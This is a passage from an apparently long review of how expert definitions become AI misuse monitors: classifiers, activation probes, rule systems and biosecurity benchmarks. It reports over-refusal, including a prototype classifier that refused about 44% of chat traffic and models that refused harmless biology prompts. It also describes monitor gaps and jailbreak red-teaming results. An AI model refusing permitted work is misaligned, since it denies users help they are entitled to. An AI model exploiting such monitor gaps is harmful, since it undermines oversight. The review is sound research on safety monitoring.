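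But not every change is an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes domain experts and lay users who also revised their criteria after seeing outputs, and asks how much of this was genuine drift and how much was a reaction to those particular outputs. Some themes became less common in the revised criteria, perhaps because the examples had narrowed people's attention. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), some users made their criteria more specific, while others broadened them.

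Adding a criterion after seeing a new kind of dangerous answer is clearly useful to someone defining misuse. Relaxing a criterion because the model often breaks it is riskier. Accepting "most" instead of "all" does little harm in a list of proper nouns, but a biosecurity expert who did the same would be fitting the definition of danger to what the model usually produces.

A recent tool called Attune also starts from outputs, but helps people compare them. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) argues that collecting criteria from examples isn't enough for scoring. People also have to identify which criteria outputs with the same score have in common, and which distinguish them from outputs with other scores. The gardener had to do something similar to explain why the lavender could stay out.

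### Agile Modeling and its successors

Google researchers have built a series of systems that let people teach a computer a visual concept in one sitting. *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow et al., 2023) uses the example of "gourmet tuna", which a sushi chef and a student may define differently. The user types a few phrases describing the concept and a few describing near misses, such as "canned tuna". The system finds matching images, the user marks 100 of them as in or out, and the system trains a small classifier on those labels. The classifier's inputs are numbers that a large pretrained model has computed for each image, so it is much like a probe.

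The system then chooses another 100 images for the user to label, and repeats this for five rounds. It picks the ones the classifier is least sure about. If p is the classifier's probability that an image belongs to the concept, the system looks for the smallest values of

|p − (1 − p)| = |2p − 1|

An image with p = 0.5 gets a score of 0 and goes to the front of the queue, while one with p = 0.9 gets 0.8 and will probably never reach the front.

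Fourteen volunteers each built a classifier for a different concept, in 24 minutes on average. The researchers also paid crowd workers to label images for the same concepts, following instructions in which the volunteers covered the difficult cases they had noticed. On the seven harder concepts, classifiers trained on a volunteer's 600 labels beat those trained on 3,000 labels from the crowd. The written instructions evidently hadn't conveyed everything the volunteers used to decide. Like Li and colleagues' test of language models as interviewers, though, this study scored its results against people's own judgements.

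*Modeling Collaborator* (2024) describes a system that uses language models for most of the work people would otherwise do. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that involves people more. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues first interviewed five professional content moderators and studied 20 definitions from the moderators' normal work. The moderators first divided a concept into parts, then looked for borderline images to test it. For example, an image of an industrial site that had become a park led them to reconsider what counts as a beautiful image.

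The moderators found the first step fairly easy and the second slow and frustrating. They had to question their own intuitions to think of a borderline case, then find one in a huge collection. Searches for similar images mostly returned ones that weren't really borderline. The searches that language models suggested often didn't account for how messy real images are, with objects cropped, blurred or half hidden.

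Agile Deliberation therefore searches for ambiguous cases for the user. A language model proposes ambiguities in the current written definition, such as salads with a creamy dressing, and the system presents a batch of images that show the same ambiguity. The user labels them and can add comments. The language model then drafts several revised definitions, and the system keeps the one that best reproduces all the user's labels so far. Wang and colleagues chose cases this way rather than by the classifier's uncertainty because a model can be confident about images that people find ambiguous.

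They tested the system in 18 sessions with nine people, none of them professional moderators. Each person used Agile Deliberation for one concept and searched and edited by hand for another. The researchers measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of images in the concept that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

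For "paid to play", a type of clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards, F1 rose from 0.48 with only a short description to 0.59 after deliberation. Working by hand raised it from 0.43 to 0.51. With only four or five people per group, the difference between these gains could easily be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that the classifiers became stricter, since precision rose from 0.35 to 0.57 while recall fell from 0.80 to 0.63. That may suit a moderator who has too many false alarms, but a biosecurity monitor that went from missing 20% of harmful requests to missing 37% might be worse even if its F1 improved.

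Every participant preferred Agile Deliberation to working by hand. One explained why working alone was difficult: "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions".

### Cases that nobody shows the expert

A definition built from cases is reliable only for similar cases. The learned soybean rule for purple seed stain, a disease that turns the seeds purple, had two sets of signs, either of which was enough for a diagnosis. One set was normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, with no mention of colour. This worked because the system had to tell apart only 17 diseases. A new disease that spoiled the seeds without affecting their size or the leaves would meet the rule for purple seed stain, whatever colour the seeds were.

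This problem is worse when harmful cases are rare. If ten exchanges in a million are harmful, an expert who labels 600 at random, as many as each Agile Modeling volunteer labelled, has about a 0.6% chance of seeing even one. Stretcu and colleagues faced a milder version, since a random sample of images was unlikely to contain enough examples of their concepts. Their system finds its first examples by searching for the user's phrases, so it finds only the kinds of cases somebody has thought to describe. Later rounds don't reliably fix this, because a classifier can be confidently wrong about a kind of case it has never seen, and such cases never reach the front of the labelling queue.

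Even a set made up entirely of harmful requests can have gaps. Suppose that one type makes up 1 in 1,000 of them. The chance that it doesn't appear among 600 random examples is

0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

so the expert would be more likely than not to miss it, and would have no verdict to correct.

Developers can fill some gaps with invented cases, as the cybersecurity specialists did for Gemini's probes. But the definition then depends on what someone thought of in advance, which correcting cases was supposed to avoid. The pathologists who built PEIRS had a steady supply of real reports that they had to interpret anyway. Biosecurity experts have no comparable supply, so they would have to spend much of their time correcting verdicts on requests that nobody has made.

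## How is a definition turned into a detector inside a model?

In most published methods for building a detector, someone writes a definition of a concept, a language model generates hundreds or thousands of texts to match it, and a classifier learns from them. The generated texts can include requests that nobody has made. The methods differ mainly in the form of the definition and in how carefully anyone checks the texts against it.

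Few of these definitions are known to have come from domain experts. Cybersecurity specialists supplied cases for the Gemini probes, but in most other projects the researchers defined the concepts themselves.

### Lists of what to block and what to allow

The constitutions that Anthropic uses to generate training data list both restricted and permitted content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about chemical weapons. The restricted list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising any Schedule 1 chemical, a class defined in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The permitted list includes describing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. The treaty already defined part of this boundary, so nobody had to elicit that part from an expert.

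A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests writes queries covering the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers expand the data by translating and rewording the texts and adding known jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). They then train one language model to classify users' messages and another to classify the replies.

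The permitted list is needed because a classifier learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. If all the harmful examples are about chemistry and the harmless ones are about cooking and travel, the classifier can separate them perfectly by detecting chemistry, and it will block chemistry students' harmless questions. Adding harmless chemistry examples to the training data prevents this because topic alone no longer separates the two sets.

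The published list also helps prevent other shortcuts. It includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing, so that the classifier doesn't simply learn to detect wrongdoing. Some harmless items reuse wording from the restricted list. For example, "release systems" appears in both lists, but it refers to weapons in the restricted list and to software in the harmless one.

Sharma and colleagues report that the permitted list reduces wrongful refusals, and that the classifiers resist attacks less well without it. The second effect probably arises because developers set the threshold to keep false alarms under a fixed limit. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons needs a higher threshold to stay under that limit, so it misses more attacks.

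The researchers' first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version, focused on chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The researchers had greatly expanded the permitted list, but they had also changed the thresholds, the data and the subject, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the list. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, where a good permitted list matters most.

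*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly released classifier, takes the idea further. Its constitution has 29 files on harmful content and 17 on harmless content, covering 490 categories in all. Each file on harmful content also describes the closest legitimate uses. The file on violence has to cover figurative language, such as "the comedian killed the audience", but the files on weapons of mass destruction don't.

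Even long lists don't settle the hard cases. When developers generate attacks automatically for training, Sharma and colleagues advise them to check that the harmless queries aren't close to the boundary, because such queries make the data noisy. This is sensible if nobody can label them correctly. But Schwarz found that his probes needed near misses most, so a specialist who could label the noisy cases might improve the classifier more than one who lengthened the lists.

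### The 2026 version adds a probe

The 2025 classifiers worked from text. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues also trained a probe on activations from every layer of the model. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a language-model classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

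Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The probe has to score a reply while the model is still writing it, although each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose that two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph, because one of the two replies has a harmful label. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to errors at tokens where the probe's score is high:

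weight of token t = exp(zₜ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here z is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over the last 16 tokens. If three successive values of z are −2, 0 and 3, their weights are under 1%, about 5% and about 95%. Training therefore focuses on the third value and barely penalises the low score at the start, so an expert can label a whole exchange without marking where the danger begins.

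The probe learned to match scores that another classifier, which the researchers had trained from Claude Sonnet 4, gave to the exchanges. Two models, rather than people, therefore turned the written lists into labeled training data, with one writing the texts and the other scoring them. Using the labels from the text-writing step instead worked about as well, so the scoring step probably did little to worsen the probe.

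The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which the researchers ran the system on real traffic and recorded its flags without acting on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries but calculates it over all queries. The difference hardly matters if nearly all traffic is harmless, and in that case the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%.

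Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. In the 2026 paper's comparison, a version of the older system refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the improvement on that measure was much smaller. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did, which the overall rate doesn't show.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this system to find its weaknesses. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight.

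This is good evidence that the system is hard to bypass, but much weaker evidence that the definition is right, because the researchers chose the eight questions in advance as ones the system should block. If the lists omitted some dangerous kind of request, getting an answer to it wouldn't have counted as a success for a red-teamer.

### Who wrote the lists?

The 2025 paper's author contributions section credits three people with "domain expertise around harm areas" but no one with writing the lists. The same section of the 2026 paper mentions neither the lists nor domain expertise. Specialists may have drafted the lists, corrected someone else's draft or only answered questions, which are very different kinds of elicitation.

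Sharma and colleagues withheld some details of the method for security reasons, but they published the chemical-weapons lists, so outside chemists can look for gaps. They also advise developers to keep updating a constitution as tests reveal weaknesses, which suggests that their own lists went through several versions.

### Matched pairs for everyday concepts

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto give a much fuller account of where their definitions came from. They built probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They use the term "delineation" for deciding which examples fall under a concept.

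The researchers drafted a definition of each concept, then asked a language model for examples without showing it the draft. Each researcher separately labelled the examples, using both the draft and their own intuition. When they noticed they were relying on something the draft left out, they added it, and they removed features that did not matter. The definition stopped changing after two or three rounds. Shankar and colleagues had seen people's criteria change similarly during grading, but here the researchers planned for these revisions and finished them before building the training set.

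They then took sentences from old books and had GPT-4o write two new sentences modeled on each, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah posts that she needs the followers to see something. Matching the sentence structure makes it harder for the probe to tell the two apart by features such as length.

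GPT-4o didn't always follow its instructions, so the researchers had it relabel every sentence using the written definition. They kept only pairs whose two sentences got different labels. The final sets had between 8,296 and 15,350 examples.

To check this relabelling, four people labelled 397 examples for ambition and 500 for envy. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.75 for both concepts, where 1 is perfect. Abdelwahab and colleagues then dropped the examples where people disagreed too much or were too unsure, which left 360 for ambition and 471 for envy. GPT-4o's labels matched the people's on 98% of the ambition examples and 93% of the envy ones. For investigation and democracy, one person labelled 500 and 600 examples respectively, and GPT-4o's labels matched on 92%.

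These figures are high, but they overstate how reliable the labels are. For ambition and envy, the check left out the cases people found hardest, and for the other two concepts, it measured agreement with one person's reading of the definition. Even at 92%, about 660 of the 8,296 labels for investigation would be wrong if the same error rate held throughout, though the rule of keeping only opposite pairs may have removed some of them. The labellers were students, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the examples were quite subjective.

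The probes did well on the researchers' own tests. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model, the ambition probe was right about 92% of the time. Control tests suggested that it was using information already in the activations. The researchers also wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences each, with the concept in only two of those sentences. On average, the probe's score rose at those two sentences and fell again afterwards, as a monitor's score should.

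However, a probe could do nearly as well on the short examples from vocabulary alone. A probe given only the average of the model's initial word representations, before any layer had related the words to one another, still reached 87% for ambition. This method failed on the longer stories.

Vocabulary was such a strong clue to which sentence expressed the concept because the two sentences in a pair had matching structures but usually different topics. Under the instructions, GPT-4o had to write a negative sentence that was irrelevant to the concept and didn't express its opposite either. Schwarz's pairs had the same topic and similar wording on both sides, which is a far harder test. A biosecurity set that followed the Toronto instructions would compare dangerous biology with texts about something else, which a permitted list is supposed to prevent.

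Still, experts benefit because the labelled sentences don't depend on any particular model. The researchers used the same sets to train probes on seven models, so an expert's work on a definition could be reused after the model it was meant for is replaced.

### Small concepts joined by rules

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) divides misuse into 23 smaller concepts, called cognitive elements. Some are instructions the model gives the user (click on something). Others are tasks (create content), behaviours (threaten) or topics (taxation).

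GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 example sentences for each element. The researchers asked the monitored model to revise each sentence while thinking about the element, such as making threats, and recorded its activations. They found that this produced a clearer signal than having the model only process the sentence. They then trained a small neural network to recognise all 23 elements. People can change a rule without retraining the network, but a new element needs its own examples.

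The published rule for phishing, which means tricking people into revealing information or clicking on malicious links, is

create content AND (click/enter OR provide/give OR personal information)

Suppose a user asks for a fake bank email telling customers to click a link. The model is creating content, and the email includes an instruction to click, so both sides of the AND are true and the rule fires. If the user only asks what a phishing email is, the model may mention clicking and passwords, but it isn't writing an article or a message, so the rule shouldn't fire.

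But a museum newsletter that invites readers to click for tickets also satisfies the rule. Phishing depends on deception, and the rule has no element for it. The elements also don't have to occur together. In the main tests, the system usually counted any element that had appeared since the start of the conversation, so a model that wrote a blog post and later told the user to click on a settings menu could trigger the rule.

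Any specialist who read the rule could point this out, which is an advantage over an ordinary probe. The formula is short, and when it fires, the system shows which elements were responsible. But someone has to compare the formula carefully with its plain-language version. The researchers' plain-language version uses "grant" where the formula has "provide/give", and these are separate elements in their vocabulary. Granting access to a computer isn't the same as giving someone information, so an expert who approved the plain-language version would have approved a slightly different rule from the formula's.

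A rule can also produce a score instead of a yes or no. For elements that must all be present, Rozenfeld and colleagues use the geometric mean of their probabilities:

rule score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)^(1/k)

If "create content" has a probability of 0.9 and "click" has 0.1, the score is their geometric mean, √0.09, or 0.3. An ordinary average would give 0.5. The lower score is preferable because a single missing element should be enough to stop the rule from firing.

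To find out whether the small concepts helped, the researchers also trained a classifier on the activations for whole misuse categories. They tested both systems on conversations that GPT-4.1 had written, including 500 harmless ones for each category on closely related subjects. The false positive rates included these:

| | Classifier for whole categories | GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.35 | 0.00 |
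| Election propaganda | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| SQL injection (an attack on databases) | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Tax scams | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Average of all nine categories | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The difference for phishing is large, but phishing was the whole-category classifier's worst result. For SQL injection, that classifier was slightly better overall, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful cases caught and the share of harmless cases passed) of 0.97, compared with 0.94 for GAVEL. GAVEL's false positive rates for e-commerce scams and racism are both 0.00 in the main results but 0.14 and 0.09 in an appendix, possibly because the thresholds differ.

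GAVEL did worse on ordinary conversations. It flagged 8.8% of those from UltraChat, a public collection of general chatbot conversations, and 0.8% from a collection of everyday dialogues. At the UltraChat rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 88,000 false alarms. The false-alarm rate in Anthropic's trial was far lower, though the two systems were detecting different things.

The rules probably account for some of the false alarms. For example, the election propaganda rule requires only that the model create content and that electoral politics come up, and most school essays about an election meet both conditions. The harmless test conversations may not have included many cases like these. Even harmless cases on the right subject can fail to reveal a flaw in a rule if nobody designs them to satisfy that rule.

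Three of the researchers had published work on automated scams, so they had relevant expertise for several categories. They also wrote the rules for racism and for conversations that reinforce delusions. Their software can now generate elements and rules from a short description, and another model checks the results. This makes adding a category much faster, but also easier to do without a specialist.

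### A broad concept left to a language model

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations. They defined "high-stakes" themselves and kept the definition loose. GPT-4o both wrote and scored the training examples.

At first, GPT-4o's examples relied too much on words that gave the answer away. To reduce this, the researchers had it describe a situation before writing what a user might say, varied the tone and style, and removed examples that a simple word-based classifier could sort too easily. The probe still treated a question about taking a food delivery out through the emergency exit as high-stakes until the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It could also miss requests that used ethical-sounding language, such as a call for "responsible money laundering".

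These are failures to learn the intended concept, and a carefully worded definition may not prevent them. An expert can help by supplying cases where the obvious words suggest the wrong label. A few may be enough, since adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its performance. In this study, GPT-4o labelled those examples too.

McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes" rather than a broader one. They respond that the people who checked the labels sometimes agreed with GPT-4o more than with one another. This is a reasonable defence for "high-stakes", because most adults can tell that medical advice matters more than dinner plans. It would be less convincing for a concept that takes years of training to apply, since untrained people might agree with the model because they made the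 same mistakes.

### Classifiers that read the policy

All these methods fix the definition in the training data, so changing the definition requires new examples, unless a GAVEL rule can reuse existing elements. A text monitor can instead read a written policy each time it judges a conversation. Developers can also use its verdicts as labels to train a probe.

In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe how they write such policies at Cisco. For harassment, they began with a public description, the workbook of a human review team and a prompt in the company's code. These sources contradicted one another on questions such as whether criticising a public figure's work counts as harassment. Berlin and Swanda debated each contradiction and wrote down a ruling. The resulting definition runs to over 300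 lines, and much of it came from decisions that reviewers had already made on real cases.

They then have models from different companies apply the document to the same conversations. When the models disagree, a language model traces the disagreement to a passage in the document and drafts a correction for a person to approve. This resembles ripple-down rules, except that disagreement between models brings the case to a person's attention.

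Pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations when they used a one-paragraph definition. Using the full document reduced this to fewer than 3 per 1,000 for the three strongest models compared, and one disagreement rate fell by a factor of 57. The short definitions had left some cases unclear, including dual-use security questions.

Berlin and Swanda also gave the full document to people and to three language models and counted how often a group of three failed to agree on the user's intent:

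| Failures to agree per 1,000 conversations | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 |

The people had trouble applying such a long document. They tended to file a conversation under one category when it belonged in several, and to react to alarming words without working through the rules. Better training would probably have helped, but the document keeps changing, and retraining people after every revision would be expensive. Some models have trouble too. The smallest GPT-5.4 model disagreed about ten times as often as the larger ones, but gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a fairly small open model designed to read policies, mostly matched the larger ones.

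Agreement between models shows that a document is clear, but a clear document can still be wrong. If a policy on biology left out an important technique, every model might let the technique through, and no disagreement would reveal the gap. Berlin and Swanda report that the models matched human experts' rulings more closely with the full document than with any shorter definition. But their tests covered harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime, where most cases don't require specialist knowledge.

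They label the user's intent and the content of the conversation separately, which could make an expert's task easier. If a user asks for a defamatory message and the model refuses, there is harmful intent but no harmful content. If a user asks for a summary of a forum thread that turns out to be abusive, the content is harmful even though the user meant no harm. An expert who has to give a single verdict must decide how to combine the two, and the developer may never learn which one the verdict was about.

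### Features that nobody chose

Researchers can also look for concepts in a model without naming any in advance. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of which are zero at any one time. Researchers hope that each entry in the list, called a feature, will correspond to one recognisable concept. Training uses no labelled examples. Afterwards, people or a language model name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

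Abdelwahab and colleagues object that this gives developers no control over which concepts they get. There may be no feature for the concept a monitor needs, and a feature found in one model may have no counterpart in another. Training also typically takes more than a billion examples and has to be repeated for each new model. Rozenfeld and colleagues likewise point out that nothing guarantees a feature for a particular safety concern. Both teams were promoting an alternative, but these objections follow from how the method works.

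A feature's name can also be misleading. Someone might call a feature "toxin production" because it is active on most texts about making toxins, even though it also responds to safety manuals and misses requests that avoid the usual vocabulary. The feature follows whatever pattern helped reconstruct the model's activations, and there is no reason to expect that pattern to match the boundary a specialist would draw. An expert could correct the boundary by labelling cases near it, but the developer would then be training a supervised classifier again. Some researchers do combine the two methods, using features as the classifier's inputs.

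Choosing concepts in advance also has drawbacks, which McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge. Each concept takes a lot of work, and a monitor will miss any risk that its designers overlooked. A feature that nobody asked for might alert an expert to something missing from every list, but the expert would still have to decide whether it was dangerous.

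## How have biosecurity experts specified what models should not help with?

When Anthropic's researchers wrote their lists for chemical weapons, a treaty that names specific chemicals had already settled part of the boundary. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, without naming any organisms. A monitor usually can't tell whether a user's purpose is peaceful.

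Biosecurity specialists have therefore had to find other ways to specify what models should not help with. Most of their published work on language models has been on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts for testing models. Specialists who write benchmarks often have to decide which requests are dangerous, and developers need the same decision from them to build a monitor.

### Listing organisms or describing effects

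Governments have long had to define dangerous biology in order to decide which research to fund. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council described seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective, in a study known as the Fink Report. These are functional criteria, because they describe what an experiment might achieve and leave open which organism it involves. US officials later adopted the label "dual-use research of concern" for research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm. Their 2012 policy required extra oversight only for work that met two conditions:

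one of 15 listed agents or toxins AND one of seven listed effects

Other US rules have also used lists. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* notes that some cover only "select agents", an official list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins.

The current US policy dates from 20 July 2026 and replaces the 2024 rules on dual-use research of concern, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. The policy's main category is "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) defines as work that enhances an agent's properties in ways that make it more dangerous. A Clemson University summary lists seven qualifying outcomes, including greater transmissibility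 and resistance to treatment. The government won't fund such research, but it may fund a project that might fall into the category if an independent reviewer examines it first.

The new policy appears to cover all pathogens, not just those on a list, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute over the policy. That removes the first condition, that the pathogen be on the list, so many more experiments could qualify.

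A list of organisms is easy to apply, and two people checking the same project should get the same answer. But it misses any organism nobody thought to include, and it catches harmless work on the ones it names. Functional criteria avoid both problems, but they require someone to predict what an experiment will do. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told reporters that the new policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. In 2025 officials paused 40 projects as possibly dangerous, and about half of them concerned one slow-spreading, treatable disease.

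SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) likewise reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. The July issue of the Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, noted a review that challenges "gain-of-function" as a way of identifying worrying research. The details are also still changing. In *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised guidance within 120 days on how to apply the policy, and a September issue of the Pandora Report (2026) covered feedback on new guidance.

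A monitor's developer faces the same choice between listing organisms and listing effects. A monitor built on a list of organisms can learn to react to their names, and it will then flag a nurse who asks how to treat an infection. A list of effects requires the monitor to infer what a request would achieve. *RefusalBench* (2026) follows the regulators' approach, grouping its prompts in threes that keep the same framing and differ only in the biological target and its regulatory risk class. This isolates the effect of the risk class, just as Schwarz's matched pairs isolated harm. But a probe trained on such prompts would learn the regulators' classes, along with any mistakes in them.

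Official definitions also leave out most of the help a chatbot might give an attacker. They govern experiments by trained scientists who apply for funding, so choosing a target or avoiding the police falls largely outside their purpose. The 2026 policy does set up a group to follow developments where AI and biology meet, but it doesn't outright ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

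### Breaking a threat into tasks

The Biothreat Benchmark Generation project provides the fullest public account of eliciting this kind of knowledge from specialists. Its pilot covered only bacteria. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) set out to measure uplift, or how much more a model helps an attacker than existing sources such as search engines do. They thought earlier benchmarks were collections of unconnected questions, which could hide that a model had answered everything needed for one particular step.

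The researchers first drafted a description of the whole process from their own experience and the literature. They then asked ten biosecurity experts to comment on the draft, above all on what was missing or wrong. The experts' current and past employers included the White House science office, the FBI and several universities. The resulting "schema" has nine broad categories, such as acquisition, production and operational security, divided into 27 elements.

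Starting from a draft makes good use of scarce experts because people often find correcting easier than composing, as the makers of ripple-down rules also assumed. The risk is that experts will accept the draft's structure and correct only its details. Here, the experts did change at least one basic assumption. The team had been thinking of a chain of steps, but dropped the word "chain" when it became clear that the process could loop back and take alternative routes. Ackerman and colleagues don't report how many categories and elements the draft had, so it's unclear how much the ten experts contributed. They also say the same ten experts validated the schema, which is a weaker check than showing it to ten new people.

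The experts then listed the tasks an attacker would have to do for each element, starting with the elements they knew best. The two main instructions were that a task had to be specific to biological weapons and still matter in five years. The second instruction keeps the list from going out of date, but it probably also steers experts away from the newest techniques, which a developer is least likely to know about.

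For each task, the experts recorded whether it was essential or merely useful, whether it depended on the circumstances, whether it was technical or operational, and how much an AI model could help with it. Recording these judgements separately avoids the problem Clancey found with MYCIN's confidence numbers. After the researchers merged duplicates, 117 tasks remained.

A purely biological definition would leave out much of the list, because production accounts for only 20 of the 117 tasks. A developer who interviewed only microbiologists would probably hear much more about those 20 than about the rest.

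### Why the project asked non-experts too

Next, 15 people wrote questions that an attacker might ask to complete each task. Seven were experts and eight were graduate students or similar people with little or no technical background in biology. At least three people, including at least one expert, worked on every task. Five people worked on each task that the experts had thought AI could help with extensively.

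Ackerman and colleagues included the non-experts because they think unskilled attackers are more likely than skilled ones to attempt an attack and to benefit from a model's help. Johnson's paradox of expertise suggests another reason, since experts with long practice may be bad at guessing what a beginner would type.

Beginners' questions are especially hard to classify. The researchers concede that prompts that would help an unskilled attacker may be "very similar, if not identical" to those of innocent beginners. This matters little for a benchmark, which measures only what the model can do, but it matters for a monitor, which has to determine whether to flag the person asking.

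The 15 people produced 2,991 questions, about 26 per task, and the researchers cut them to 1,361. They removed questions that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, merged those that meant the same thing, and set aside those that applied to terrorism in general. These cuts make sense for measuring uplift, but someone building a monitor might want to restore some of the questions. A question that any search engine can answer gives an attacker no new ability but may still reveal what the attacker is planning.

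### Experts who have never seen the real thing

Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody involved in developing such benchmarks or taking part in their study has ever planned or carried out a biological attack. This is a more basic limitation, because all of them have to reason from past cases and general knowledge.

Biosecurity experts have had less chance to test their judgment than the experts who built the successful expert systems. PUFF's lung specialist had interpreted many real tests. A biosecurity expert knows microbiology or terrorist groups well, but must deduce the rest and almost never finds out whether the deduction was right. The researchers tried to compensate by recruiting people who had assessed real threats for governments or studied past cases in depth. They still warn that attackers may think of something no expert has considered, and they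 recommend combining benchmarks with red-teaming.

In the project's second paper, the team turned the questions into prompts for a model. It planned to offer people incentives to write useful prompts, borrow others from existing benchmarks, and run simulations in which participants played attackers of varying skill. The team would then try to answer each prompt with ordinary search tools and keep the ones it couldn't answer that way.

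The final set has 1,010 prompts. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, tried it on an open model and had 15 experts rate 942 of the replies. Each expert rated between 200 and 400, which works out at roughly three to six experts per reply. They used five separate scales:

- how accurate the reply was
- how complete it was
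- how novel it was
- how likely an ordinary user would be to accept it
- how hazardous it would be if it became public.

Separate scales let a developer see why a reply got its score. A reply can be accurate and complete but harmless because the information is widely known, and a single danger score would hide that. The drawback is that rating was laborious, because the replies were long and had no answer key. Three of the experts tried a prototype rating tool that sometimes skipped prompts, and all three eventually went back to the older tool.

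### BioTIER's three tiers

The Biothreat project measures how much a model could help an attacker. A monitor's developer more often needs to know which requests a model should refuse, and BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, addresses that directly. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, divide biological requests into three tiers:

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
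|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

The researchers defined the tiers first, then divided each into themes and the themes into categories. They developed this taxonomy with the research organisation RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fifteen specialists with PhDs then wrote all 542 prompts by hand. Every prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus to be included. Afterwards the team looked for gaps in coverage, partly with language models, and had specialists write more prompts to fill them.

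The middle tier covers requests for which the right response can depend on who is asking. The specialists marked these requests without having to guess the user's identity from the text, and left the developer to check it. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that checking has limits, because people can share passwords and a real researcher can have bad intentions. The tier's name also became outdated quickly, since the US government replaced its policy on dual-use research of concern in July 2026, the month BioTIER came out.

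BioTIER combines lists with functional criteria. The tiers depend mainly on what someone could do with the requested information. A separate tag marks prompts about select agents, so a developer can apply stricter rules to those. Some prompts name no organism, so a model can't do well just by recognising names. The specialists also varied the tone and length of the prompts and how explicit the dangerous requests were.

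Requiring consensus makes each label more trustworthy, but it probably also removes the hardest cases, as McKenzie and colleagues' filtering did. The paper says that the labels involve subjective judgement about where risk begins, but its main text doesn't report how often reviewers failed to agree on a prompt.

### Where models go wrong

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models between April and July 2026. The models correctly refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 prompts in the two restricted tiers. Most models answered over 98% of the 144 prompts that everyone should be able to ask. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of restricted prompts but also answered the smallest share of harmless ones, 76.3%.

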